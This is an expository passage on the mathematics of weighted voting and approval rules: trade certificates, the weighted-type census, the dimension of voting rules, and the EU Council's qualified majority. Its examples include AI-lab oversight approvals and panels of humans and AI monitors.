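Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July 2026, requires final approval of the company's Risk Reports from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These reports assess the dangers of Anthropic's AI models and explain whether the benefits justify them. The same two people also decide whether the risk assessment is adequate for any development or deployment plans that depend on it. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so they do not vote separately on every release.

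Both people must approve, so the rule is [2; 1, 1]. They inform the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust only afterwards, so neither body has a say in the decision. If the two bodies are included as members, each has weight 0 and the rule is [2; 1, 1, 0, 0].

A stricter rule applies when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks that other companies' models already pose. The board and the trust must then also explicitly approve the report. If each body counts as one member, the rule becomes [4; 1, 1, 1, 1]. Because the board and the trust have a veto under this rule but no influence in the ordinary case, a single set of weights cannot describe both cases. The company first has to decide which procedure applies.

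Other parts of the policy use different rules for the same four members:

- **Changing the policy.** The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. If making a proposal counts as approving it, the rule is [3; 1, 1, 1, 0], because the board can go ahead without the trust's agreement.
- **Finding that a report is heavily redacted.** Any one of the four can make this judgement, so the rule is [1; 1, 1, 1, 1]. For the most capable models, the finding makes an external review compulsory.

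All of these rules can be written as weighted votes when the board and the trust each count as one member. This can change if the individual directors and trustees are the members. Suppose, for illustration, that the board has five directors, the trust has three trustees, nobody sits on both, and each body decides by majority. The stricter rule would then require majorities from two separate panels, and it could not be written as a weighted vote. Adding the chief executive and the officer to every group in the usual certificate would prove this. The company could still operate the rule easily, since each body only has to report its own result.

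OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a decision with three participants. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a powerful model needs before the company deploys it. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

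OpenAI (2025) also noted in a February update that the committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. The release cannot go ahead during the delay, so this power works as a veto. If the committee's decision not to delay counts as approval, the release rule is [2; 1, 1, 0] for the leadership, the committee and the advisory group. The advisory group may influence the outcome through its expertise, but its recommendation has no formal weight because the leadership can overrule it.

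### The schemes compared

In the table below, *h* is the number of humans and *a* is the number of monitors. "Equal to the quota" means the member can approve alone.

| Scheme | When weights exist | Weights, or a trade that rules them out |
|---|---|---|
| *k* approvals, including a human | With one human always; with more, unless *k* is between 3 and *a* − 1 | [7; 3, 3, 2, 2, 2] for *k* = 3, *h* = 2, *a* = 3; otherwise trade one human for two monitors |
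| Two humans, or any *k* approvals (*h* at least 2) | Unless *k* is between 4 and *a* | [6; 3, 3, 1, 1, 1] for *k* = 4, *h* = 2, *a* = 3; otherwise trade one human for two monitors |
| Veto holders and *t* of *n* others | Always | *n* − *t* + 1 for each veto holder, 1 for each other member |
| One human alone, or *k* monitors | Always | Equal to the quota *k* for each human, 1 for each monitor |
| *i* humans and *j* monitors | If all humans or all monitors must approve | [6; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1] for both of two monitors and two of three humans; otherwise swap a human and a monitor |
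| *i* humans or *j* monitors | If *i* or *j* is 1 | Equal to the quota for members who can approve alone; otherwise swap a human and a monitor |
| Monitors from two providers | If at most one provider has several monitors | [4; 3, 3, 1, 1, 1] for one, one and three monitors; otherwise swap monitors from two providers |
| A human decides if two monitors disagree | Always | [2; 1, 1, 1] |
| Three monitors, then two engineers, then a lead | Never | Swap a monitor and an engineer |
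| Article 14(5), with *n* qualified people | Always | [2; 1, …, 1] |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports, ordinary case | Always | [2; 1, 1, 0, 0] |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports, stricter case | If the board and the trust each count as one member | [4; 1, 1, 1, 1]; with separate majorities, swap a director and a trustee |
| OpenAI's major releases | If the leadership and the committee each count as one member | [2; 1, 1, 0] |

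## Where the small-committee results stop

For panels of up to five members, every ranked rule can be written as a weighted vote, and each weighted rule has only one set of smallest whole-number weights. Whenever a rule has no weights, a swap between two approving groups can prove it. These results, and some related ones, fail one after another as panels grow.

| Result | Largest panel for which it holds |
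|---|---|
| Every ranked rule has weights | 5 |
| Every decisive rule has weights | 5 |
| Every decisive rule has rough weights | 6 |
| Every weighted rule has a unique set of smallest whole-number weights | 7 |
| The same, if interchangeable members must have equal weights | 8 |
| If a rule has no weights, a trade between two approving groups proves it | 8 |

### Six members: ranked and decisive rules without weights

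Kurz counts 1,171 types of ranked rule on six members, of which 1,111 can be written as weighted votes. The other 60 include the previous section's rule for two humans and four monitors, which requires three approvals, at least one from a human. Under each of these 60, two approving groups can trade members so that both fail, but a one-for-one swap never makes both fail.

An organisation that only wants to give each member a certain share of power does not need these 60 types. *Are weighted games sufficiently good for binary voting?* (2020) compares rules by the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices, two standard measures of how often a member's vote decides the outcome. On either index, each of the 60 types has a weighted rule that gives the members exactly the same power. But the two rules differ in which groups can approve, so the match is little help to an organisation that wants to guarantee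 a human approval.

With six or more members, decisive rules can also lack weights. Suppose six monitors, A to F, must choose between two options. Four votes are enough to win, and the organisation chooses which side wins each of the ten possible three-three splits. Any set of choices gives a decisive rule. Gvozdeva and Slinko give an example in which the winning sides in six of the splits are ABD, ACF, BCE, ADE, BEF and CDF. Each monitor is on the winning side three times and on the losing side three times, so whatever the weights, the six winning sides together weigh as much as the six losing sides. But weights would have to make every winning side heavier than its opponent, so the rule has none, however the organisation decides the other four splits.

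A casting vote avoids the problem. If A's side wins every three-three split, the rule is [4; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1].

### Seven members: a decisive rule without rough weights

The rule in the six-monitor example still has rough weights. Each monitor can have a weight of 1, with a quota of 3 and a separate list that settles which groups weighing exactly 3 can approve. Gvozdeva and Slinko prove that every decisive rule with up to six members has rough weights. Von Neumann and Morgenstern already knew that some decisive rules with seven members do not.

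Their example has seven members, A to G, who form seven teams of three: ABC, CDE, AEF, ADG, BEG, CFG and BDF. An action passes if all the members of at least one team approve. Any two teams share exactly one member, and however the members split into two sides, exactly one side contains a complete team, so the rule is decisive. Geometers call this arrangement the Fano plane.

Suppose the rule had rough weights. Each team can approve and the four members outside it cannot, so each team would weigh at least as much as the other four members. Each member is on three of the seven teams and outside the other four, so adding up the seven comparisons would make three times the total weight at least four times the total weight. This is possible only if every weight is zero. No quota works with such weights, so the rule has no rough weights.

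### Eight members: two sets of smallest weights

For panels of eight members, 154 types of weighted rule have two different sets of smallest whole-number weights. *On Minimum Integer Representations of Weighted Games* (Freixas and Kurz, 2011) gives the example [12; 7, 6, 6, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2], which Saburo Muroga and colleagues found in a census of threshold functions.

The organisation can exchange the last two members' weights, 3 and 2, without changing the rule. The exchange could change an outcome only if the other approving members' weights added up to exactly 9, and no combination of 7, 6, 6, 4, 4 and 4 does.

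The last two members cannot have equal whole-number weights if the quota stays at 12 and the other weights stay at 7, 6, 6, 4, 4 and 4. The member with weight 7 can approve together with the last two, so the last two must have a combined weight of at least 5. A member with weight 6 cannot approve together with them, so their combined weight must be less than 6. Their weights must therefore add up to exactly 5, which is impossible for two equal whole numbers. Doubling the quota and the other weights allows the last two a combined weight of 10, or 5 each, which gives [24; 14, 12, 12, 8, 8, 8, 5, 5].

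If interchangeable members must have equal weights, the smallest weights are again unique for every rule on eight members, but not for every rule on nine. In Kurz's nine-member example, [46; 33, 13, 12, 9, 8, 8, 7, 2, 2] and [46; 33, 13, 12, 10, 8, 8, 6, 2, 2] are the same rule, and their weights have the same total. The fourth and seventh members' weights differ by 2 in the first version and by 4 in the second, so the gap between two weights is a poor guide to how much more influence one member has.

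### Nine members: trades between two groups are no longer enough

Freixas and colleagues checked every ranked type on eight members. Of these, 2,730,164 have weights. The other 13,445,024 all fail the *2-trade test*, meaning that some trade of members turns two approving groups into two that cannot approve. With nine members, some rules pass this test but still have no weights.

One of their examples has four kinds of member. Suppose that the panel consists of a lead, two engineers, three advanced monitors and three basic monitors, ranked in that order. Any of these groups can approve, and a higher-ranked member can always take the place of a lower-ranked one:

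- the lead and one advanced monitor;
- two engineers and one basic monitor;
- one engineer and two advanced monitors;
- one engineer, one advanced monitor and two basic monitors;
- three advanced monitors and two basic monitors.

No trade between two approving groups makes both fail, but a trade between three does. Start with the lead and one advanced monitor, and two separate groups that each have one engineer, one advanced monitor and two basic monitors. Rearranging them can produce these three groups:

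- the lead and three basic monitors;
- both engineers;
- three advanced monitors and one basic monitor.

All three fail, so the rule has no weights.

Other nine-member rules pass even the test with three groups. Gvozdeva and Slinko construct one from members with weights 1, 2, 5, 6, 10, 100, 101, 105 and 106. A group can approve if its total weight is above 112 and cannot if it is below. Of the eight groups that weigh exactly 112, four can approve. The table identifies each member by weight.

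| Weighs 112 and approves | Weighs 112 and fails |
|---|---|
| 106, 6 | 106, 5, 1 |
| 105, 5, 2 | 105, 6, 1 |
| 100, 6, 5, 1 | 100, 10, 2 |
| 101, 10, 1 | 101, 6, 5 |

Each member appears equally often in both columns, so the table is a certificate of length 4, and no shorter one exists. A trade leaves the total weight unchanged, while every approving group weighs at least 112 and every failing group at most 112. A certificate can therefore contain only groups that weigh exactly 112, all of which are in the table. Each of the four heaviest members is in only one row, so a certificate must use both groups in a row equally often. The member with weight 2 is in the approving group of the second row and the failing group of the third, so those rows must appear equally often. The member with weight 10 likewise makes the third and fourth rows appear equally often. The member with weight 6 then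 makes the first row appear as often as the others, so every certificate uses all four rows.

### The census from one to nine members

In Kurz's figures, weighted rules quickly become rare among ranked ones as committees grow. For each committee size, the last three columns give the largest values that any weighted rule needs when written with its smallest whole-number weights.

| Members | Ranked types | Weighted types | Share with weights | Largest weight | Largest total | Largest quota |
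|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 100% | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 117 | 117 | 100% | 5 | 15 | 9 |
| 6 | 1,171 | 1,111 | 95% | 9 | 33 | 18 |
| 7 | 44,313 | 29,373 | 66% | 18 | 77 | 40 |
| 8 | 16,175,188 | 2,730,164 | 17% | 42 | 202 | 105 |
| 9 | 284,432,730,174 | just under 1 billion | 0.35% | 110 | 568 | 295 |

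At least for a rule picked at random from the census, a ranking of members is therefore strong evidence that the rule can be written with weights on a panel of six, but almost no evidence on a panel of nine. The rules organisations actually write are more likely to have weights because they usually have only a few kinds of member.

Ranked rules are themselves rare among approval rules. *On the number of inequivalent monotone Boolean functions of 8 variables* (2021) counts about 1.4 × 10^18 types of rule for eight members, ranked or not. For nine members, Pawelski's *On the Number of Inequivalent Monotone Boolean Functions of 9 Variables* (2023) counts about 7.9 × 10^35. Both totals include the two trivial rules, one that passes everything and one that passes nothing.

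### Why weighted rules become so rare

There are more than 10^278 possible rules on twelve named members. If every group of seven or more approves and every group of five or fewer fails, the 924 groups of six can approve or fail in any combination, which alone gives 2^924 rules.

Weights can express only a tiny fraction of these rules. Each choice of twelve weights and a quota is a point in a 13-dimensional space. For each group, the points where its total weight equals the quota form a flat surface. Moving a point without crossing any of these surfaces changes no group's outcome, so the rule stays the same. The number of weighted rules is therefore at most the number of regions the surfaces create.

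Irmatov (2020), in *Singularity of {±1}-matrices and asymptotics of the number of threshold functions*, uses an upper bound on the number of regions that goes back to the 19th-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. For twelve members, the bound is less than 10^35. Irmatov proves that the bound becomes almost exact as panels grow, and that the number of weighted rules on *n* members grows roughly like 2 to the power *n*². This count allows negative weights, so the number of weighted approval rules is smaller.

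### How large the weights can get

The largest weight a rule can need also has a known upper limit. At a corner of the region that the linear program's inequalities define, enough of them hold as equations to determine all the weights and the quota. The coefficients in these equations are only 0, 1 and −1. Cramer's rule, a formula for solving linear equations, gives each weight and the quota as one determinant divided by another, with the same denominator throughout. Multiplying by that denominator leaves whole numbers no larger than the largest possible determinant of this kind.

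Kawana and Matsui (2021), in *Trading Transforms of Non-weighted Simple Games*, credit Muroga's 1971 book on threshold logic with the argument that, on a panel of *n* members, no weight needs to exceed the largest determinant of an *n*-by-*n* table of zeros and ones. That determinant is at most (*n* + 1)^((*n* + 1)/2) / 2^*n*. It equals the largest weight in Kurz's census for each panel size up to six. With nine members, the largest determinant is 144, but the largest weight that any rule needs is 110.

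For twelve members, the formula limits the weights to 4,248, and Kawana and Matsui's own bound limits the quota to 12,867. A computer handles such numbers easily, but a human reviewer would struggle to tell which groups can approve by looking at twelve four-digit weights.

Some rules on large panels need enormous weights. The upper bound on the weights grows roughly like *n* to the power *n*/2, which is faster than any fixed number raised to the power *n*. Diakonikolas and Servedio (2009), in *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions*, report that a bound of this kind was known by 1961, and that more than thirty years later Johan Håstad found rules that need weights growing at a comparable rate. Noga Alon and Van Vu later extended this work. Much smaller weights can be enough if the organisation accepts an approximation of the rule.

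A solver may return fractions even when the rule has modest whole-number weights. Kawana and Matsui give a quick way to turn them into whole numbers without looking for a common denominator:

1. Start with weights and a quota *q* for which every approving group weighs at least *q* and every failing group at most *q* − 1.
2. Multiply each weight by the number of members *n* and round down.
3. Multiply *q* − 1 by *n*, round down and add 1 to get the new quota.

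Multiplying the weights by *n* widens the gap between the total weights of approving and failing groups from 1 to *n*. Rounding down then lowers each member's weight by less than 1, so any group's total falls by less than *n*, which is too little to close the gap.

### How long certificates can get

The threshold-logic researcher Robert Winder showed that no fixed certificate length is enough for panels of every size. For each panel size, however, there is a limit on the length needed, and several authors have narrowed it down.

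Taylor and Zwicker proved that a certificate for *n* members never has to be longer than 2^(2^*n*). Gvozdeva and Slinko reduced this to (*n* + 1) × *n*^(*n*/2). Their proof also uses determinants, to limit how often each group has to appear in a certificate. Kawana and Matsui lowered the limit on length further, to the largest determinant of a table of zeros and ones with *n* + 1 rows and columns.

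Taylor and Zwicker showed that long certificates are sometimes necessary, using a family of rules named after I. Gabelman. For any *m* of at least 2, Gabelman's rule on (*m* + 1)² members is *m*-trade robust but has a certificate of length *m* + 1. Gvozdeva and Slinko get longer certificates from smaller panels by extending the quota-112 construction. They start with a set of small weights in which several pairs of groups have equal total weight, and add one heavy member for each pair. Five small weights and four such pairs give the nine-member rule above.

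| Bound on the longest certificate needed | Formula | 9 members | 12 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least (Taylor and Zwicker) | √*n*, rounded down | 3 | 3 |
| At least (Gvozdeva and Slinko) | (*n* − 1)/2, rounded down | 4 | 5 |
| At most (Kawana and Matsui) | (*n* + 2)^((*n* + 2)/2) / 2^(*n* + 1) | 521 | 12,867 |
| At most (Gvozdeva and Slinko) | (*n* + 1) × *n*^(*n*/2) | 196,830 | 38,817,792 |
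| At most (Taylor and Zwicker) | 2^(2^*n*) | 2^512 | 2^4096 |

Using the exact determinant lowers Kawana and Matsui's limit for nine members from 521 to 320. Gvozdeva and Slinko show that some rules with 14 members need a certificate of length 7, one more than their general formula gives.

The gap between 5 and 12,867 for twelve members is wide, but most rules without weights have a certificate of length 2. Gvozdeva and Slinko treat the length of a rule's shortest certificate as a measure of how close the rule comes to having weights, with a greater length meaning it is closer.

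### What it costs to test a rule

How much computation it takes to test a rule depends largely on how the organisation has written the rule down. If it has listed the minimal approving groups, the linear program also needs the maximal failing groups, and there may be far more of them. For example, if twelve members form six pairs and any pair can approve, there are six minimal approving groups but 64 maximal failing ones, because each maximal failing group contains exactly one member of each pair. With 60 members in 30 pairs, there are more than a billion maximal failing groups.

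A rule like this is not ranked, so a tester can reject it without listing the failing groups. According to Kawana and Matsui, Uri Peled and Bruno Simeone published an algorithm in 1985 that takes any list of minimal approving groups and decides in polynomial time whether weights exist. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Peled and Simeone also showed that all the maximal failing groups of a weighted rule can be found in polynomial time.

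The list of minimal approving groups can still be very long. A rule that requires approval from any 6 of 12 members has 924 such groups, and one that requires any 12 of 24 has 2,704,156.

A formula such as "both humans, and either the security lead or any four monitors" is much shorter, but it can be hard to tell from the formula whether the rule can be written with weights. A fast test for all formulas would also solve the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some set of answers to yes-or-no questions meets a list of conditions such as "yes to question 1 or no to question 3". Computer scientists know of no method that is fast in every case, and most believe that none exists.

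The connection becomes clear if we turn the questions into a panel. Each question gets two members, one for "yes" and one for "no", and four more members, A to D, join them. An action can pass in two ways:

- More than half of the members who stand for answers approve.
- The approving members answer every question, meet every condition, and include A or B as well as C or D.

If no set of answers meets all the conditions, a group can meet them only by giving both answers to some question. If it also answers every other question, it contains more than half of the members who stand for answers, which is already enough to approve. The second way of passing therefore lets no additional groups pass, and the rule can be written with weight 1 for each member who stands for an answer and weight 0 for A to D.

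If some set of answers does meet the conditions, the members who stand for those answers can approve with A and C, or with B and D. Swapping C and B between these two groups leaves one with A and B and the other with C and D, and both fail. The rule therefore can't be written as a weighted vote with a quota. A test for whether it can would also show whether any answers meet the conditions.

This difficulty matters only for large panels. A computer can instantly apply the formula to all 4,096 groups in a twelve-member panel, but a panel of 30 has about a billion groups, and a panel of 50 has about a million billion.

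### When members come in a few kinds

Many results still hold for large panels if the members fall into a few classes. With one class, the rule is a *k-of-n* rule, which can always be written as a weighted vote with a quota.

Freixas and colleagues proved that the 2-trade test is always enough when there are two classes. The weights then depend only on the ratio of a higher-ranked member's weight to a lower-ranked member's. Comparing an approving group with a failing group gives either a lower or an upper limit for this ratio. Weights exist exactly when the highest lower limit is below the lowest upper limit. When the limits conflict, the groups that produced them always lead to a certificate of length 2.

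Suppose a panel has twelve monitors, four built on a large model and eight on a small one. An action passes if any three large monitors approve it, or any two large and two small, or any one large and five small. The ratio of a large monitor's weight to a small one's is *r*.

| Can approve | Cannot approve | Limit on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One large and five small | Eight small | *r* is more than 3 |
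| One large and five small | Two large and one small | *r* is less than 4 |
| Two large and two small | One large and four small | *r* is more than 2 |

The other comparisons do not tighten the limits on *r*. A ratio of 3.5 works, so each large monitor can have a weight of 7 and each small one a weight of 2, with a quota of 17. If the organisation adds a ninth small monitor but the nine small monitors still cannot approve without a large one, *r* must be both more than 4 and less than 4, which is impossible. Two approving groups, each with one large and five small monitors, can then trade members so that one has two large and one small, the other has nine small, and neither can approve.

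Freixas and Kurz prove that the smallest whole-number weights are also unique when a panel has two classes of members, however many members there are. No other whole-number weights for the same rule give any member a smaller weight. The failure of uniqueness at eight members therefore cannot affect such a panel.

Weighted rules still become rare as the number of members grows. For *n* members, there are F(*n* + 6) − (*n*² + 4*n* + 8) ranked types with exactly two classes, where F is the Fibonacci sequence with F(1) = F(2) = 1. At most *n*⁵/15 + 4*n*⁴ of these are weighted, and this bound grows much more slowly than the total. With 40 members, fewer than 1% are weighted. Many other two-class rules, such as those that require majorities in two separate panels, are not ranked.

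With three classes, the 2-trade test identifies every rule without weights for panels of up to ten members. At eleven members, Freixas and colleagues found four ranked types that pass the test but have no weights. In their counts, which run to 17 members, a trade between at most three groups was always enough to show that a rule has no weights. They left open whether this holds for all larger panels with three classes.

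The 2-trade test is also enough to tell whether a tiered rule in which every condition must hold can be written as a weighted vote, however many tiers it has. With *n* members there are 2^*n* − 1 types of such rule. On a panel of six, 61 of the 63 types can be written as weighted votes, and on a panel of twelve, 1,123 of the 4,095 can.

A search for certificates can save time by starting only from barely sufficient groups, which would no longer be sufficient if any member were removed or downgraded. For two classes, and for tiered rules in which every condition must hold, trades between two such groups are still enough. In general, however, this restriction may make the certificates longer. For three of the 60 ranked six-member types without weights, a certificate of this kind needs three groups. Freixas and colleagues construct rules with three classes for which the number of groups needed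 grows without limit as the panel grows.

### A panel of twelve monitors

The organisation can rely on the 2-trade test for twelve monitors of two kinds. There are 2,384 ranked types, and the ratio of the two weights determines each of them. The rule needs only one entry for each combination of approval counts from the two kinds. With six monitors of each kind, that makes 49 entries instead of one for each of the 4,096 possible groups of monitors.

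Three kinds give far more possibilities:

| Ranked types with twelve members of three kinds | Number |
|---|---|
| Have weights | 113,211 |
| Have no weights, and a trade between two groups proves it | 773,186 |
| Have no weights, but proving it takes a trade between three groups | 14 |
| Total | 886,411 |

About 13% of the ranked types have weights. The 2-trade test gives the wrong answer for only 14 types, but the rules it misses can look ordinary. For example, a panel might have three monitors built on a large model, four on a medium one and five on a small one. An action passes with five approvals if at least one comes from a large or medium monitor. It also passes with four approvals if at least two come from large or medium monitors, including at least one from a large monitor.

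One large, one medium and two small monitors can therefore approve together. Take three such groups that between them contain all three large monitors, three different medium ones and all five small ones, with one small monitor appearing twice. They can be rearranged into these groups:

- **The three large monitors.** They have only three approvals.
- **Three medium monitors and one small one.** They have four approvals, but none from a large monitor.
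- **The five small monitors.** They have five approvals, but none from a large or medium monitor.

All three fail, so the rule cannot be written as a weighted vote. No trade between two approving groups can show this, because the rule belongs to a family that Freixas and colleagues proved to be 2-trade robust.

For three kinds of monitor, the organisation should therefore run the linear program rather than rely on the 2-trade test. The program has four unknowns, a weight for each kind plus the quota, and at most 125 combinations of approvals to check. If each of the twelve monitors has a different role, the program has 13 unknowns and up to 4,096 groups to check. A computer can still do this easily, but if no weights fit the rule, the shortest proof of that may need five or more groups.

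## Carrying out a rule that no single weighted vote can express

An organisation can carry out a rule that no single weighted vote can express by combining several weighted votes. The members give their verdicts once, a computer adds them up under each set of weights, and the action goes ahead only if every total reaches its quota. For example, the one-of-each rule, which requires approval from at least one human and at least one monitor, needs two weighted votes. For a panel of two humans and two monitors, these are [1; 1, 1, 0, 0] and [1; 0, 0, 1, 1], where the first number is the quota and the rest are the members' weights, with the humans listed first.

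### One vote for each maximal failing group

Every approval rule can be written this way. Kurz and Napel (2015), in *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council*, give a short proof of this result, which goes back to Taylor and Zwicker:

1. List the maximal failing groups, which are those that would approve if any other member joined.
2. For each of them, set up a vote in which the group's own members have weight 0, everyone else has weight 1, and the quota is 1.
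3. Let an action pass if it passes all of these votes.

Each vote passes if at least one approval comes from outside a particular maximal failing group. If the approving members are not enough, they all belong to some maximal failing group, and that group's vote fails because it gives them a total of 0. If they are enough, no failing group can contain them all, because adding approvals never turns a pass into a fail, so every vote counts at least one approval from outside its group.

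The *dimension* of a rule is the smallest number of weighted votes that reproduce it when an action must pass them all. Weighted rules have dimension 1. The one-of-each rule has dimension 2, because no single weighted vote can express it and two are enough to cover its two maximal failing groups, {H1, H2} and {M1, M2}.

In the mirror version, an action needs to pass only one of several votes. Each minimal approving group can have its own weighted vote, in which its members have weight 1, everyone else has weight 0, and the quota is the size of the group. The smallest number of votes that can express a rule this way is its *codimension*. The one-of-each rule has four minimal approving groups, but two votes are again enough. The vote [3; 2, 0, 1, 1] requires H1 and at least one monitor, and [3; 0, 2, 1, 1] requires H2 and at least one monitor.

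### Finding the smallest number of votes

One weighted vote can often reject several maximal failing groups, which reduces the number of votes needed. Two failing groups are *incompatible* if two approving groups can trade members and become them. No weighted vote can accept both approving groups and reject both failing groups, so rejecting incompatible groups takes separate votes. If a rule has *k* failing groups and every two of them are incompatible, its dimension is at least *k*.

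Suppose three providers supply two monitors each, and an action needs approvals from at least two providers. The maximal failing groups are {A1, A2}, {B1, B2} and {C1, C2}. The approving groups {A1, B1} and {A2, B2} can trade members to become {A1, A2} and {B1, B2}, so those two failing groups are incompatible, as is every other pair. The dimension is therefore 3. For each provider, the rule needs a weighted vote that passes only if another provider's monitor approves, so each additional provider with two monitors adds a vote.

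Most of the schemes that an earlier section found could not be written as a single weighted vote need only two. "Three approvals, at least one from a human" combines a count of all approvals with a count of human approvals. A rule that requires majorities in two separate panels uses one vote for each panel. Canada's amendment rule combines a count of provinces with a count of population. Kurz and Napel also list two real rules of dimension 3, those of Hong Kong's Legislative Council and of the Council of the European Union before November 2014.

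### Rules that need a very large number of votes

The number of weighted votes needed can depend on whether an action must pass only one of them or all of them. In the previous section's rule, twelve members form six pairs, and any complete pair can approve an action. If passing any one vote is enough, the organisation needs six votes, one for each pair. If an action must pass every vote, the organisation needs 32.

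This rule has 64 maximal failing groups, each with one member from every pair. Suppose two of them differ in at least two pairs, so that one contains A1 and B1 and the other contains A2 and B2. If they swap B1 for A2, each group has a complete pair and can approve. The swap doesn't change their combined weight, so no single weighted vote can reject both original groups and approve both new ones. Among any three of the 64 groups, at least two differ in two or more pairs. Each vote can therefore reject at most two of the 64, and the rule needs at least 32 votes.

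Thirty-two votes are enough because each vote can reject two failing groups that differ only in the first pair. In that vote, both members of the first pair have weight 1. In every other pair, the member who belongs to both groups has weight 0 and the other member has weight 2. With a quota of 2, every complete pair passes, but each of the two failing groups has a total weight of only 1.

With 60 members in 30 pairs, the same argument gives 30 weighted votes if an action needs to pass only one of them, and more than 500 million if it must pass them all. For the dual rule, which requires at least one approval from every pair, the two numbers are swapped. Kurz, Molinero and colleagues (2016), in *Dimension and codimension of simple games*, also present examples in which the dimension grows in proportion to the panel's size while the codimension grows exponentially.

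The dimension can be large even when the members are ranked. *A note on the growth of the dimension in complete simple games* (2020) constructs ranked rules with only two member classes whose dimension grows exponentially. For 60 members, its formula gives a dimension of more than 400,000. Yet the organisation can express each of these rules with at most four weighted votes if it may combine them with both "and" and "or". *On the Construction of High Dimensional Simple Games* (2016) concludes that joint votes cannot describe every rule compactly, but suggests that rules of small dimension may be close enough to the others for practical purposes.

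Finding the dimension is also hard. Even when a rule is already written as a set of joint votes, finding the smallest such set is NP-hard. A method that was fast in every case would also quickly solve the satisfiability problem from the previous section.

### The voting rule of the EU Council

The Council of the European Union, in which ministers from the member states vote on laws, has the largest dimension known for a rule in use at a major political institution. Under the Treaty of Lisbon, whose voting rules took effect in November 2014, a proposal passes by qualified majority in either of two ways:

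- at least 55% of the member states support it, and they represent at least 65% of the EU's population;
- at most three member states fail to support it.

With 28 members, 55% meant 16 states, and the second condition required the support of at least 25. This prevents three large countries from blocking a proposal on their own. Using the 2014 populations, Kurz and Napel counted 30,340,718 approving groups, of which only ten depend on the second condition. Each of the ten lacks three of the six largest countries: Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain and Poland.

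Without those ten groups, two joint votes would be enough, one for states and one for population. With them, the rule has many incompatible failing groups. For example, take these two groups that can pass a proposal:

- every country except Germany, France and the United Kingdom, which passes because it has 25 members;
- every country except France, Poland, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Sweden, which has 22 members and 71.3% of the population.

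If the first group trades Poland and Hungary for Germany, it has 24 members and 64.8% of the population. The other group then has 23 members and 64.9%. Both new groups fall just short, so no single weighted vote can reject them and still accept the two original groups.

Kurz and Napel used trades like this one to find seven failing groups that are all incompatible with each other, so the dimension is at least 7. Using one weighted vote for each maximal failing group would take 7,179,233 votes, but they found by computer that 13,368 are enough, which puts an upper limit on the dimension. They challenged other researchers to determine its exact value.

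Chen, Cheung and Ng (2019), in *An upper bound on the dimension of the voting system*, cut the upper limit to 24. They made 22 versions of the population vote, one for each country outside the six largest. Each version adds 33,349,058 to the weight of its country, which is the largest population shortfall among the ten special groups. All ten groups contain all 22 smaller countries, so they pass every version. A group that falls short of 65% and lacks one of the smaller countries fails that country's version. Only one kind of group that should fail still passes all 22 versions, the one made up of Germany, France and all the smaller countries. One more vote rejects it by requiring support from the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain or Poland. The 24th vote is the count of 16 states.

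*Improved lower bound on the dimension of the EU council's voting rules* (Kober and Weltge, 2020) raised the lower limit on the number of weighted votes the EU Council's rule needs to 8. Kober and Weltge chose 15 failing groups and worked out which of them one weighted vote can reject together while still passing every approving group. Many pairs cannot be rejected together. Neither can five sets of three, because in each case three approving groups can trade members to become the three failing ones. They then proved that seven such votes cannot reject all 15 groups.

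*Determining the dimension of the EU Council voting rule* (Ley and Merkert, November 2026) gives eight weighted votes that together reproduce the rule exactly for 28 members and the 2014 populations. Combined with the lower limit, this proves that the dimension is 8. One of the votes requires 16 states. In the other seven, each of the 22 smallest countries has its population as its weight, so the search only had to find the quota and the weights of the six largest countries. This restriction shrank the search enough for a computer to finish it in less than ten seconds.

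The weights in these votes have to be very precise. In one vote, Germany has a weight of 80,778,980, France, Italy and Spain have 46,507,585 each, the United Kingdom has 46,083,986 and Poland has 38,495,468. The quota is 277,972,216. Germany, France and the 22 smaller countries together have 277,972,215, so they lose this vote by one point. Rounding the weights to the nearest thousand could change the rule.

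The figure of 8 may not apply to the Council today, because the United Kingdom has left and populations have changed. Using 2018 populations without the United Kingdom, Chen and colleagues could only show that the dimension is between 8 and 1,362.

Software that allows both "and" and "or" can carry out the Council's rule with three weighted votes. A proposal passes if it meets both the state-count and population quotas, or if at least 25 states support it. Kurz and Napel prove that three is the minimum. Their results also show that switching to "or" alone would not help, because the rule would then need at least 2,000 weighted votes (its codimension).

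### Rough weights and a list of ties

Another way to carry out some rules is to use rough weights, with a separate list to decide the groups whose total weight exactly equals the quota. For the previous section's decisive rule for six monitors, the list contains ten approving groups, one from each way of splitting the monitors into two groups of three.

This is useful only if few groups are exactly at the quota. Gvozdeva and Slinko prove that every rule with a veto holder has rough weights, but the simplest choice of weights doesn't help. If the veto holder has weight 1, everyone else has weight 0 and the quota is 1, then every group that contains the veto holder is a tie, so the list has to contain the entire rule.

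Better weights may shorten the list. For example, the software release needs a release manager, at least one of two monitors and at least one of two humans. If the manager has weight 3, everyone else has weight 1 and the quota is 5, the only ties are the six groups with the manager and exactly two others. The four groups with one monitor and one human approve, while the two with both monitors or both humans fail.

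The Fano plane rule, under which any of seven teams of three can approve an action, has no rough weights, as the previous section showed. Gvozdeva and Slinko show that a certificate proves rough weights impossible if it includes the full panel among its approving groups and the empty group among its failing groups. With rough weights, no approving group weighs less than a failing group, and the full panel weighs more than the empty group, so the certificate's approving side would weigh more than its failing side. That is impossible because each member appears equally often on both sides.

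In this certificate for the Fano plane rule, the approving groups are the seven teams and the full panel. The failing groups are the empty group and the seven sets of four members left when one team is removed from the panel. Gvozdeva and Slinko prove that no certificate of this kind has fewer than eight groups on each side.

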